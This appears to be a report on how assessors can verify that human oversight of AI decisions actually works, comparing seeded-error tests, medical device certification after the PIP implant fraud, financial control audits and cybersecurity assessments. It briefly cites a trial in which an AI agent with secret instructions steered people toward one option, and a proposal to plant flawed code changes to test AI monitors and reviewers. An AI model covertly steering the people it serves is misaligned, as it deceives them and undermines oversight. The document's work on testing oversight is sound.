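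After the test, the assessor goes through the results with each reviewer, including the false alarms, and asks what they looked at and why they decided as they did. Reviewers may let the same error through for different reasons. One never opened the payslip, another saw the right income but assumed the model had used other information, and a third noticed the mistake but let it stand, expecting trouble from a manager. Only the first two failed to detect the error. Managers should not use a few misses to discipline anyone, or reviewers will start to override anything that looks like a test.

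Airport software can tell a screener about a fictional threat straight away, which helps the screener learn. But in a team of six, a reviewer who is told about a seeded error may describe it to everyone else within hours. The lender's assessor should wait until a round of live testing has ended to discuss the errors with reviewers, then use new errors in the next round. Ghanem recommends keeping test sets confidential and replacing them regularly.

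Seeded errors can also help improve the software. If several reviewers missed an error because the payslip was hard to find, the lender can move the payslip to the main screen and test both versions with new errors of similar difficulty. Langer and colleagues suggest experiments of this kind to compare oversight designs, and medical device manufacturers run usability tests for a similar purpose.

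### Errors that both monitors and people miss

The detection rate depends on the share of errors that reach a reviewer and the share of those that the reviewer catches, but a test that starts in the reviewers' queue measures only the second. Pistillo and colleagues propose an end-to-end measure for frontier AI developers that would cover both. In a controlled test, a company would place deliberate flaws throughout the activity of its AI agents, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers. It would then report the share that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers missed. The proposal cites airport screening and US clinical laboratories, which must test samples whose known results are withheld from them alongside samples from real patients.

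Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has already tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by placing failures in real records of agents' work. As of November 2026, no company had published a comparable test of the people who review the work after the monitors do.

The combined figure would be most useful alongside a separate result for each stage. Because people at these companies read so little of what the agents do, an end-to-end test would mostly measure the monitors. If people read one flagged record in 2,000, chosen at random, a company would need about 80,000 flagged test cases for people to read 40 of them. The company could much more easily add 40 flawed records directly to the set that people read and test the monitors separately.

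Pistillo and colleagues suggest a similar test for major decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to release a model. AI agents would submit some deliberately flawed proposals, and the company would report how many the decision-makers overrode. They draw on a recent trial in which people whose AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen the same option anyway. A company that adopts the test should therefore give some decision-makers the same choice without an agent's recommendation.

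## How medical device certification checks that controls are real

For about nine years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a European conformity mark, although most of them contained the wrong silicone gel. PIP listed the right gel in its paperwork, and the notified body that certified the company found its quality system in order at every audit. EU lawmakers later added surprise visits and product tests to medical device certification. Assessors of AI oversight can copy some of these methods. Device makers also use a well-established method to test whether people can use a product safely.

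### Twelve audits and the wrong gel

Under the rules at the time, a manufacturer of high-risk devices chose its own notified body, which reviewed the design file and audited the quality system. PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. PIP's design file specified a medical gel from the supplier NuSil. *Situation update on checking procedures performed by the health authorities* (2012), a report by Afssaps, the French agency then supervising medical devices, lists 12 TÜV audits from the first certification in July 1997 to January 2010, all of which ended in PIP's favour.

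According to Afssaps' *Silicone filled breast implants manufactured by POLY IMPLANT PROTHESE (PIP)* (2010), most of the implants that PIP made from 2001 onwards contained a different gel from the one in the file. PIP mixed this gel itself, without a written procedure, and concealed how much it had used. At least 90% of the gel was a silicone oil bought from distributors of industrial chemicals, and another ingredient came from a product for protecting electronic components.

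The French agency missed the fraud too. Its inspectors visited the factory in June 2001 and found only NuSil gel. They noticed that PIP had mixed the gel's two components in the wrong ratio in one batch (2.7 to 1 instead of 3 to 1). PIP suggested a weighing error and promised better quality control, and the agency closed the matter. It didn't inspect PIP again for almost nine years. During that time it had five to nine device inspectors for several thousand manufacturers and distributors.

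The evidence that exposed PIP came from outside the audits. A surgeon in Marseille reported ruptured implants from 2008 and kept asking for an explanation. In November 2009, one of the agency's experts passed on a tip with photographs of containers of an undeclared raw material. Discussions with the company had failed to explain the ruptures, according to ANSM's *PIP Breast Implants* (2013), a summary by the agency's successor.

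The agency gave PIP five days' notice of its inspection in March 2010 because the inspectors did not suspect fraud. One of them told Le Quotidien du Médecin that they had come to find out why the implants were rupturing. Their first day, spent on the design file, went well. But an inspector had received a photograph of undeclared silicone drums the day before the visit. *The great French breast implant scandal* (Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet, 2012) reports that the inspectors noticed six discarded containers of industrial silicone at the factory. They took and sealed samples of the implants, and laboratory analysis confirmed that PIP had used a different gel. TÜV had completed its last favourable audit seven weeks before the inspection.

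The inspectors therefore succeeded because they had a specific suspicion, looked at the materials in the factory and tested the product, not because of surprise. An AI assessor would repeat TÜV's mistake if they reviewed the hypothetical lender's procedure for approving changes to the threshold but never read the threshold in the live software.

### What a certifier owes to patients

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had received PIP implants in 2008, sued TÜV for damages. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) what a notified body had to do.

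In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look through the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. In a case note of the same name, the British barristers Palmer and Campbell (2017) point out that the court recognised the protection of patients as the purpose of the notified body's role. The CJEU left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages.

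Schmitt lost her case in Germany later that year. In France, the Cour de cassation, the country's highest civil court, overturned a judgment in TÜV's favour in October 2018, and the Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in May 2021. One issue in the French litigation was whether PIP's purchases of approved gel, too small for the number of implants it sold, should have alerted TÜV. TÜV maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

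The CJEU was interpreting a directive that the EU has since replaced, so its ruling does not settle what duties notified bodies have to people under the AI Act. The ruling still offers a sensible rule for planning an assessment. An assessor who finds review entries dated after the refusal letters can't defend a favourable verdict by saying that the plan required checking only 59 files.

### Surprise visits and product tests

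The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 now requires much of what the CJEU found the old directive did not. Under its Annex IX, a notified body must:

- audit the manufacturer at least once every 12 months
- make at least one unannounced visit every five years, without disclosing its schedule, and test a sample of products from the factory or the market
- keep reviewing samples of the technical files for medium-risk devices
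- for the highest-risk devices, test essential parts or materials and, where appropriate, compare the quantities bought or made with the number of finished devices

Comparing the quantities could have exposed PIP without anyone opening an implant. Comparing the lender's decision log with invoices from its credit reference agency is the same kind of test.

Five years is a long interval between unannounced audits. In 2013, soon after the scandal, the European Commission recommended one at least every three years. Its *Cost-savings* (2025), a working paper published with a plan to simplify the regulation, estimates that manufacturers will hold 20,555 quality system certificates, which would mean about 4,100 unannounced audits a year. The paper assumes that one auditor spends a day at a small company, for about €12,200 including travel, and that two auditors spend two days at a large one, for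 about €48,900. It gives the total cost as €200 million in the text but €628 million per five-year cycle in the detailed calculation, and uses the higher figure to estimate the savings.

The same calculation covers fees and travel but not the problems that auditors found. The Commission argues that visits on a fixed schedule add little at companies that consistently comply, but nobody can check that claim without data on those problems.

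After the PIP fraud, Afssaps inspected six implant manufacturers. It formally ordered two to comply and sent a third a draft decision because that company had not told its notified body about major changes. Notified bodies also audited these companies, yet the inspectors still found serious problems. Three out of six is not an estimate of the rate among manufacturers in general, because the inspectors worked for a public authority and looked at one kind of product just after a scandal.

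### The plan to visit only when there is a reason

The Commission proposed in December 2025 to replace many of the fixed checks with checks based on risk.

| Check | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Regular audit | Every year | Every two years for manufacturers with a good record and no safety concerns |
| Unannounced audit | At least once every five years | Only for cause, such as incidents or earlier violations |
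| Review of technical files after certification | Regular samples | Only for cause |
| Certificate | Expires after five years at most | No general time limit, but periodic reviews |

The current rules still apply. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee kept most of the proposed revisions, with some changes. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Member states must also agree.

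MedTech Europe (2026), the industry association, supports the change because notified bodies could adapt their audits to a company's risks and record. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the Commission would also be able to set rules on how notified bodies conduct unannounced audits and sample tests. EPF, which represents patients, wants lawmakers to ensure that simplification does not weaken checks on devices already in use.

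PIP is a difficult case for the proposal. By 2008 it had passed every TÜV audit for eleven years, so its record would have supported fewer visits. The incident reports gave little reason for an extra one. At the end of 2009, the rupture rate based on reports from health professionals was 0.11% for PIP implants and 0.12% for those of a competitor, Sebbin. Adding PIP's own reports raised its rate to 0.61%, but the agency discounted these because it thought PIP simply reported more ruptures than other manufacturers did. By January 2012, after the scandal prompted doctors to report many more cases, the rate based on their reports alone was 1.03%.

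On the other hand, TÜV's regular audits didn't catch PIP either, and notified bodies could spend the money they save on more thorough visits. The best approach is probably to move most visits to companies that give cause for concern but keep some for companies chosen at random. Random visits would deter fraud at companies with clean records and show how often the risk signals miss a problem. The second reason applies to AI oversight too. If the lender's assessor looked only at files that applicants had complained about, they would miss every wrongful refusal that drew no complaint.

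### Watching people use the device

A device can match its technical file exactly and still harm a patient because a nurse misreads the screen. Device makers look for such problems through usability validation. The international standard, IEC 62366-1, requires a final evaluation of the situations in which a mistake could cause harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives more detailed advice in its 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*.

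The manufacturer first identifies the critical tasks, those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. For an insulin pump, these might include entering a dose and responding to a blockage alarm. The manufacturer then recruits people who resemble the intended users, not its own employees, and gives them the training real users would get. These participants use the final version of the device in realistic conditions. If nurses will use the pump on a noisy ward at night, the test room should have similar noise and lighting.

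Observers record errors, near misses and visible difficulties without helping. Afterwards, they ask the participants what they think happened. The FDA does not set a pass rate, because the cause and possible consequences of each error matter more than the number of errors. If one participant in fifteen enters ten times the right dose because the decimal point is hard to see, the manufacturer may have to change the display.

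The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group, while IEC 62366-1 sets no number. The FDA's figure draws on a 2003 study by Laura Faulkner, in which 60 people used a web-based timesheet program. Random groups of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average and never less than 90%, while some groups of five found only 55%. Medical devices may have rarer problems than a timesheet program, and the chance of seeing a problem falls quickly as the problem gets rarer.

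| Share of users who would make the error | Chance that at least one of 15 participants makes it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 96% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 1% | 14% |

Fifteen participants are enough to find most of the common faults in an interface, but too few to show that dangerous errors are rare. Even if all 15 complete a task correctly, the true error rate could be as high as 18% (at 95% confidence).

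A sample of 15 is also too small to measure a detection rate precisely. Suppose the company that sells the lender's scoring software gives 15 loan officers a wrongful refusal each, and 12 catch it. The observed rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 96%, so the company couldn't tell whether reviewers would meet the lender's 75% mark. It would learn more from finding out why the other three failed. If they saw the mistake but couldn't find the override button, the company could fix the screen before selling the product.

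Usability validation for AI devices should also include some scenarios with errors deliberately seeded in the AI's output. Users of older devices mostly had to operate controls and read measurements correctly, but users of an AI device may also have to reject a plausible but wrong result. A study in which the AI is always right can't test whether they do. A manufacturer could therefore pass a conventional test with a screen that makes it very easy to agree with the AI and awkward to disagree.

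### AI devices under two laws

An AI program that looks for tumours on scans has to meet both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. In June 2025, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and its AI Board, which bring together national authorities, published joint guidance on how the two laws apply together. The guidance is not binding and predates the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act.

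Under the guidance, AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device law requires a notified body to assess the device. Software in the lowest risk class, which the manufacturer can usually certify itself, normally falls outside the high-risk rules. The manufacturer goes through one assessment for both laws and can keep one set of technical documentation and one quality management system.

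Medical device law and the AI Act overlap most usefully on human oversight. Device law requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors, taking account of users' knowledge, training and workplace. Article 14 of the AI Act adds that people must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. A manufacturer can cover much of both in one usability study by asking radiologists to work through realistic scans, some with wrong AI results, and recording whether they notice and correct the errors. A notified body should be sceptical if the manufacturer's only evidence for Article 14 is a paragraph in the manual telling doctors to use their own judgment.

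In 2024, Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, published a questionnaire for assessing AI devices, based on one from the German notified bodies. It treats devices whose models continue to learn during use as generally impossible to certify unless the manufacturer keeps them within the limits it has validated. This is stricter than the approach many companies take to hosted language models. The restriction also makes sense for oversight, because a doctor who has learned where one version tends to fail may not notice the errors of the next.

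The arrangement may not last. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would also reduce audits, would move medical devices to the part of the AI Act's list of product laws where the high-risk requirements don't apply directly. The Commission would then have to write equivalent rules into device law, as it must now do for machinery. Until it did, a notified body would have to judge human oversight mainly through the existing requirements on risk and usability, which do not mention an override. EPF has warned against weakening AI oversight in making this change.

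### Borrowing these methods for AI oversight

Unannounced checks are even more useful for software settings than for factories. PIP would have needed time to hide its drums, but an administrator at the lender could change the threshold from 0.70 back to 0.80 in a minute. The assessor and the lender could agree in advance that, on a day the assessor chooses, an administrator will export the live settings within an hour of being asked. Such checks matter most if the software keeps no change history, or keeps one that the same administrator can edit.

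The French inspectors chose the implants themselves, took three samples of each and had the samples sealed before they went to the laboratory. The lender's assessor can similarly choose the files, watch the export and immediately calculate a checksum, so that anyone can later verify that nobody altered the copy.

Laboratory tests are a less useful model for checking AI oversight. A chemist can identify the gel in an implant with one test because the gel will be the same next week. The assessor has to repeat a test of human reviewers over time, since a reviewer who catches an error on Monday may miss the same one on Friday. An unannounced visit doesn't solve this problem, because reviewers will read more carefully once they see the assessor.

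The biggest gap is that device assessors see little of what happens in hospitals. They visit manufacturers and suppliers, and learn about daily use mostly from reports that manufacturers collect, which can be badly incomplete. Only 62 health establishments had reported problems with PIP's silicone implants before the recall at the end of March 2010, but another 146 reported problems by the end of 2011. Mistakes in overseeing AI can be harder to notice than a ruptured implant, which causes an injury that a surgeon can see. If a tired radiologist accepts an AI program's wrong "no tumour" result, the cancer may not appear for a year, and nobody may connect it with the program.

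A hospital that buys a certified program therefore still has to sample its own records and test its own radiologists, as the lender does with its reviewers.

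## How financial auditors and supervisors test controls

Financial auditors work inside the company they audit and test controls that its staff run every day, whereas device assessors rarely enter the hospitals that use a device. In many of these controls, a manager checks a computer-generated report, which is much like the work of the hypothetical lender's six reviewers. Supervisors of banks and trading firms have also had to decide how a company can prove that its staff can stop a machine, follow up its warnings or challenge its results.

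### Ranking the evidence

Under AS 2201, auditors test a control's design first, usually with a walkthrough, and then its operation. The PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of American public companies, ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Test | Example at the lender |
|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asking a reviewer whether they check the payslips |
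| Observation | Watching the reviewer check them |
| Inspection of documents | Reading the notes the reviewer made on the file |
| Re-performance | Checking the same payslips independently and comparing the results |

Auditors cannot conclude from inquiry alone that a control works. They need more evidence for a riskier control, one that is more likely to fail or whose failure would do more damage. The PCAOB lists factors that affect this risk, such as a history of errors, a change in the volume of work, new staff and the amount of judgment involved. It generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on a person, if the company's general IT controls work. Almost all these factors raise the risk of the lender's review, which depends on individual judgment and had a backlog during the year. Auditors therefore need to test the reviewers more than the routing software,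 although the software is easier to test.

Auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it works. They also have to vary their tests from year to year so staff can't predict them. If an assessor asked the lender for the same threshold export every January, staff would soon learn to expect the request, and the test would cover only the settings in place that month.

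Auditors may rely on tests by a company's own staff if the staff are both competent and objective. Competence can't make up for a lack of objectivity. The lender's assessor could use a sample that internal audit had drawn and checked, but not one from the head of lending's team, even if that team knows the files best.

### Why a signature proves little

In auditing, a management review control is a manager's check of a report, estimate or comparison. For example, a finance director might compare each month's spending with the budget, ask about large differences and sign the report. In October 2013, the PCAOB's staff published advice on testing such reviews in Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11. The alert also covers the accuracy of computer-generated reports, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Warns of Deficiencies in Internal Control Audits*.

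The staff warned that checking for a signature provides little or no evidence that a review was effective. The lender's signed review entries have the same problem. The auditor has to find out what the reviewer did and whether the review was precise enough to catch an error that matters. This depends on what the reviewer expected to see, how large a difference would prompt questions, what was done about differences that large, and whether the underlying data were right.

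A hypothetical file shows how these questions apply to the lender. The model read an applicant's monthly income as €2,150 and proposed a refusal with confidence 0.62. Loan repayments of €800 would have taken 37% of that income, above the 35% limit in the lender's policy. But the payslips show an income of €2,400, so the repayments would have taken only 33% and the applicant qualified. The reviewer kept the file open for 18 minutes, confirmed the refusal, signed it and wrote "income too low".

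| Auditor's question | Evidence to look for in this file |
|---|---|
| What did the reviewer expect, and on what basis? | An income figure worked out from the payslips, separately from the model's |
| How large a difference calls for follow-up? | A written limit, such as 5% |
| What did the reviewer do about differences above the limit? | An explanation of the €250 gap, or a corrected income |
| Were the underlying data accurate and complete? | Payslips and a credit record that are current and belong to this applicant |

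The review would pass a test that required only a signature, a date and a reason. It fails on the first and third questions, because the reviewer recorded no income figure of their own and didn't explain the gap.

The second question is about design. The payslip income is about 12% higher than the model's figure. If the lender told reviewers to follow up only differences above 15%, this reviewer could have followed the procedure and still confirmed a wrongful refusal. A 5% limit would have caught the error. It is tight enough for this applicant, because the decision changes at an income of about €2,286, roughly 6% above the model's figure, but it would be too loose for an applicant closer to the policy limit. The lender could avoid the problem by having reviewers recalculate the repayment share for every file.

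Reviews of summary figures are usually less precise still. The PCAOB notes that some high-level monitoring can reveal possible breakdowns in other controls without being precise enough to catch the errors themselves. A manager at the lender might investigate only if the weekly refusal rate rises by five percentage points, which is roughly 115 extra refusals on about 2,300 applications a week. The queue contained an estimated 18 wrong proposals a week, so the manager could study the chart carefully all year and never have reason to investigate.

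Reviewers often leave no record of their reasoning, so the auditor has to ask for it. For *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (2020), the CAQ, an American audit industry body, interviewed accounting staff who performed such reviews and, separately and without management present, their outside auditors. The lender's assessor could similarly ask each reviewer alone how large an income discrepancy they would question. If the answers range from 2% to 20%, the team has no common standard.

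### What inspectors find in the auditors' own work

Auditors often make mistakes when testing controls. The PCAOB inspects a selection of their audits each year and reports those in which the auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion. Its August 2026 reports cover the 2025 inspections of the six largest firms. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) compares the rates of such audits with those of earlier years.

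| Firm | Deficient, 2023 | Deficient, 2024 | Deficient, 2025 | Deficient 2025 audits with faults in work on controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% (3 of 64) | 2 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% (3 of 64) | 3 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% (6 of 64) | 4 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% (8 of 64) | 7 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% (9 of 27) | 5 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% (10 of 29) | 3 |

Of the 312 audits, 39 were deficient, and 24 of those had faults in the auditors' work on internal controls. In 11 of the 24, inspectors criticised the auditors for not evaluating the specific procedures that reviewers had performed.

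Several cases closely resemble the lender's problems. In one, described in PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), a financial company had a team that independently checked the risk ratings of commercial loans. The team had not finished its planned reviews for the year, and the auditors did not take this into account. At another company, the auditors did not examine how the person approving software changes decided that staff had tested them properly. That omission also undermined the auditors' test of an automated control that used data from the same system. Similarly, the lender's unapproved threshold change affected every later test of the review queue.

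The PCAOB's 2026 report on Grant Thornton describes a company that reviewed only sales shipments above a set value. The auditors tested no control over shipments below that value. The lender's confidence threshold leaves a similar gap.

The PCAOB's 2026 report on BDO describes the most serious case, the only one of the 312 audits in which an inspection led to a restatement or a changed opinion. Managers at a health care company had reviewed the values of businesses it planned to sell, but their check against accounting rules did not work as designed, and the auditors did not notice. The company had valued some assets at less than zero and had to restate its accounts after the inspection. A deficiency means that the auditor could not have known whether the accounts were right. It does not necessarily mean that they were wrong, as CAQ's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* points out.

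These rates do not describe audits in general, because inspectors choose most of the audits they review for their risk. At KPMG and Deloitte, inspectors also picked 24 audits at random and found none deficient, but a sample this small rules out only a deficiency rate above about 12%. Smaller firms may do worse. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) gives a deficiency rate of 39% across all the firms the PCAOB inspected in 2024.

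It is also unclear how much audits have improved. The combined deficiency rate for the four largest firms fell from 20% to 8% in a year. EY credits its own result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) estimates the chance of such a large drop occurring at random at about 1 in 14,000 and suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The article calls this explanation speculative, and it is hard to check because the inspection process is confidential.

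### Kill functions in algorithmic trading

Investment firms that trade by algorithm can lose large sums in minutes, as Knight Capital did. EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 therefore requires them to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. A firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Compliance staff must be able to use the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who can.

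The function can't undo a completed trade. Similarly, the lender's duty manager can stop new decisions but can't recall a letter that an applicant has already opened. Monitoring therefore has to detect problems while they can still be stopped. The regulation requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the event.

Each firm must assess its own compliance every year. Its risk management function writes a validation report, internal auditors (if the firm has them) audit it, and senior management approves it. As part of the assessment, the firm must test whether its trading systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand stress. The tests must use twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months, and must not disrupt live trading.

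The lender could easily adopt this rule. Suppose its busiest hour in six months brought 200 applications. The test would run at 400 an hour, and a stop that took the full 15 minutes would let about 100 decisions through, compared with about 20 at the average rate. The lender might decide 15 minutes is too long.

A weakness of annual self-assessment is that the firm assesses its own work. In August 2025 the FCA, which applies the UK's version of these rules, published a review of trading firms that found shortcomings in some of their self-assessments.

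An earlier FCA case shows what such an assessment can miss. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up had listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss them all without reading the rest. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million in 2024 and criticised it for having no control that would have blocked the whole order and for escalating internal alerts slowly.

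An assessor who checked only whether the system produced a warning and let the trader respond would have passed this control. A better test would show traders one serious warning among a screen full of routine ones and see whether they stop. The firm should automatically block errors too large for anyone to have intended, rather than rely on a person to stop them.

### Testing alerts about suspicious payments

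Banks use software to flag payments that might involve money laundering. An investigator then closes each alert or passes it on, and the bank reports suspicious activity to the authorities. This is human review of a machine's output, and testers have to check three parts of it.

An independent reviewer tests the investigators by re-investigating a random sample of closed alerts and checking whether each file supports the reason for closing. A reason such as "consistent with customer's business" means little unless the customer's business is recorded in the file.

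The bank tests the threshold by examining payments just below the level that triggers an alert, as U.S. Bank's investigators did before the bank stopped the tests. Suppose an expert re-decides 100 of the lender's refusals with a confidence between 0.80 and 0.85 and finds that 5 were wrong. That is close to the 4% error rate among refusals that reached a reviewer, so the model's confidence would be a poor guide to which refusals need checking, at least around 0.80. The lender should then add a random selection of high-confidence refusals to the review queue.

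The third test, for coverage, checks whether all the relevant payments enter the software. New York's financial regulator requires the banks it licenses to test their monitoring from end to end, including how they map and code the data that go into it.

TD Bank's American business had monitoring software, written procedures and staff who investigated alerts. But according to the US Department of Justice, 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024. The bank had excluded all domestic electronic transfers through the automated clearing house, most cheques and several other types of transaction. Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties.

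Even a perfect re-examination of TD Bank's closed alerts would have covered only the 8% of volume that the software monitored. Testing just below the thresholds would not have helped, because the excluded payments had no threshold. An assessor would have had to list every type of payment the bank handled and check which ones the software received. The lender's assessor should do the same with applications from branches, brokers and the mobile app before looking at any reviews.

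### Challenging the model itself

Bank supervisors also expect someone independent to question the models a bank uses. In 2011 guidance, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, called this "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. The agencies have since moved to revise their approach, so an assessor should check which text applies to a particular bank. Such guidance sets out what supervisors expect but is not legally binding.

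The 2011 guidance makes effective challenge depend on three things:

- incentives, which are stronger if the challengers are separate from the developers and their pay does not depend on approving the model
- competence, including enough technical knowledge to analyse the model
- influence, which comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers

Influence is probably the easiest to overlook, because a bank can hire excellent validators and ignore them. To test it, an assessor can check what the bank changed in response to the validators' criticisms from the past two years. If they raised 30 objections and the bank changed nothing, either all 30 were mistaken or the challenge was not effective. Validators who raised no objections deserve as much suspicion as a reviewer who never overrides.

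The lender's reviewers can't provide this kind of challenge, since each sees one refusal at a time. A reviewer may correct a misread payslip without knowing that the model misreads every payslip from the same employer. The lender needs someone who looks for patterns in the overrides and has the authority to get the model fixed. Otherwise, the reviewers will keep correcting or missing the same error.

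### Where accounts and AI decisions differ

Financial auditors give their opinion on controls as of the last day of the company's financial year. If a company replaces a faulty control and the new one runs long enough before that date for the auditor to test it, the PCAOB does not require the auditor to test the old one for that opinion. Under this rule, the lender could restore the 0.80 threshold in September and receive a clean opinion in December, even though the 6,000 applicants whose refusals skipped review had already received their letters. An assessor of AI oversight should therefore report on the whole period and treat the repair as an improvement only from the date it was made.

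Auditors also concentrate on errors large enough to matter to readers of the accounts, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a total. If the lender wrongly refuses one applicant and wrongly approves another for the same amount, its total lending is unchanged despite the two errors. The assessor therefore has to count wrong decisions, keeping wrongful refusals separate from wrongful approvals.

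The biggest difference between auditing accounts and assessing AI oversight is in how the right answer can be established. An auditor can compare the cash in the accounts with the bank's statement, or count the goods in a warehouse. The lender's assessor can reconcile the number of applications, reviews and letters in the same way, but not the quality of the decisions, because nobody can look up the right decision on a borderline loan.

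Much of financial auditing is uncertain too. The inspection reports discuss many estimates, such as what an acquired business is worth or how many loans will default. Auditors commonly test an estimate by examining how the company reached it, or by making their own and comparing the two. The second method works only if the auditor's assumptions are sound. In one case in the PCAOB's 2026 report on Deloitte, the auditors made their own estimate of how many customer debts would go unpaid, but had no reasonable basis for their assumptions.

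Re-performing loan decisions carries the same risk, so the assessor should measure how often the experts agree before relying on them. Suppose two loan officers independently decide the same 200 files and disagree on 10, or 5%. That is more than the 4% of model proposals that the first officer judged to be wrong, so the choice of officer could change the result considerably. The assessor can ask the officers to settle each disagreement by citing the lending policy, and report the files they can't settle as disputed. If many files are disputed, the lender needs to clarify its policy before anyone can say how often its reviewers are right.

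## How cybersecurity assessors test controls

Companies that buy software usually can't inspect a supplier's security themselves, so they ask for an independent assessor's report or certificate. The amount of testing behind these documents varies widely. In 2026, a dispute over the American start-up Delve raised the question of whether some of the testing had happened.

### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST SP 800-53A

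A SOC 2 report is an American accountant's opinion on the controls a company uses to protect its customers' data. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, sets the criteria. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, commonly three to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and results.

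Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The company also writes its own list of controls. The report may therefore leave out the hypothetical lender's six reviewers, as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may.

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. In the first stage of certification, auditors read the documentation and judge whether the company is ready for a full audit. In the second, they interview staff, watch them work and sample records to check whether they follow the documented system. Annual visits follow over a three-year cycle, as with ISO/IEC 42001. Customers usually receive only the certificate, which contains no test results.

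NIST SP 800-53A is a manual for assessing the security and privacy controls that US agencies use. It breaks each control into statements that an assessor must find either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The assessor can examine documents and settings, interview staff, or test a mechanism by running it. For each method, the assessor also chooses a depth (how closely to look at each item) and a coverage (how many items to look at and how to choose them). Each can be basic, focused or comprehensive.

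Depth and coverage are separate choices, and an assessor of AI oversight should report both. An expert who spends an hour on each of five loan files examines them in great depth but covers few cases, while a program that checks the review times of all 24,000 logged cases covers every case in almost no depth.

### One control under each scheme

Suppose the lender's procedure requires an administrator to close people's accounts within 24 hours of their leaving. This matters for oversight because somebody could otherwise confirm refusals in the name of a reviewer who no longer works there. Suppose also that 40 people with access to the scoring system left during the year, and that three of their accounts stayed open for weeks in August while the administrator was on holiday.

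| Assessment | What the assessor might do | Would it find the three late closures? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1, as of 31 December | Read the procedure and follow one recent departure | No, because the accounts were closed by then |
| SOC 2 Type 2, October to December | Compare departure and closure dates for a sample | No, because August is outside the period |
| SOC 2 Type 2, January to December | Do the same for the whole year | Only if the sample includes one of them |
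| ISO/IEC 27001, first stage | Check that the procedure exists and names somebody responsible | No |
| ISO/IEC 27001, second stage | Question the administrator and sample some departures | Perhaps, depending on the sample |
| NIST SP 800-53A, comprehensive | Examine all 40 departures, interview the administrator and try to sign in with closed accounts | Yes, if the account history is intact |

A random sample of 10 departures would miss all three late closures about 41% of the time. The sign-in attempt can reveal an account that the software lists as closed but that still works, for example through the mobile app.

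Customers should check which months a Type 2 report covers, not only its type.

None of the three schemes requires an assessor to measure how many wrong AI outputs a reviewer catches. A SOC 2 auditor tests a control as the company has worded it, so if the lender promises only a timely decision, the auditor tests only the timing.

### Testing live systems without warning the defenders

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires some financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing. Testers imitate attackers who might target the firm, to see whether it notices and responds. National or European authorities select firms based on their importance to the financial system and their technology risks. The selected firms include large banks, major payment companies and the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers of securities.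 The invented lender would probably be too small to be selected.

A selected firm must run a test at least every three years, unless its authority sets a different interval. The test covers live systems that support critical or important functions, and the active phase lasts at least twelve weeks. Inside the firm, only a small control team knows about the test. This team manages the risks and can suspend the test, while the staff who defend the systems work as usual.

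Once the active phase is over, the control team tells the defenders about the test. The testers and defenders each write a report, then go through the events together and compare what each side did and saw. The firm sends its authority a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing the weaknesses. The authority then attests that the firm ran the test as the rules require, which doesn't mean that the defenders did well.

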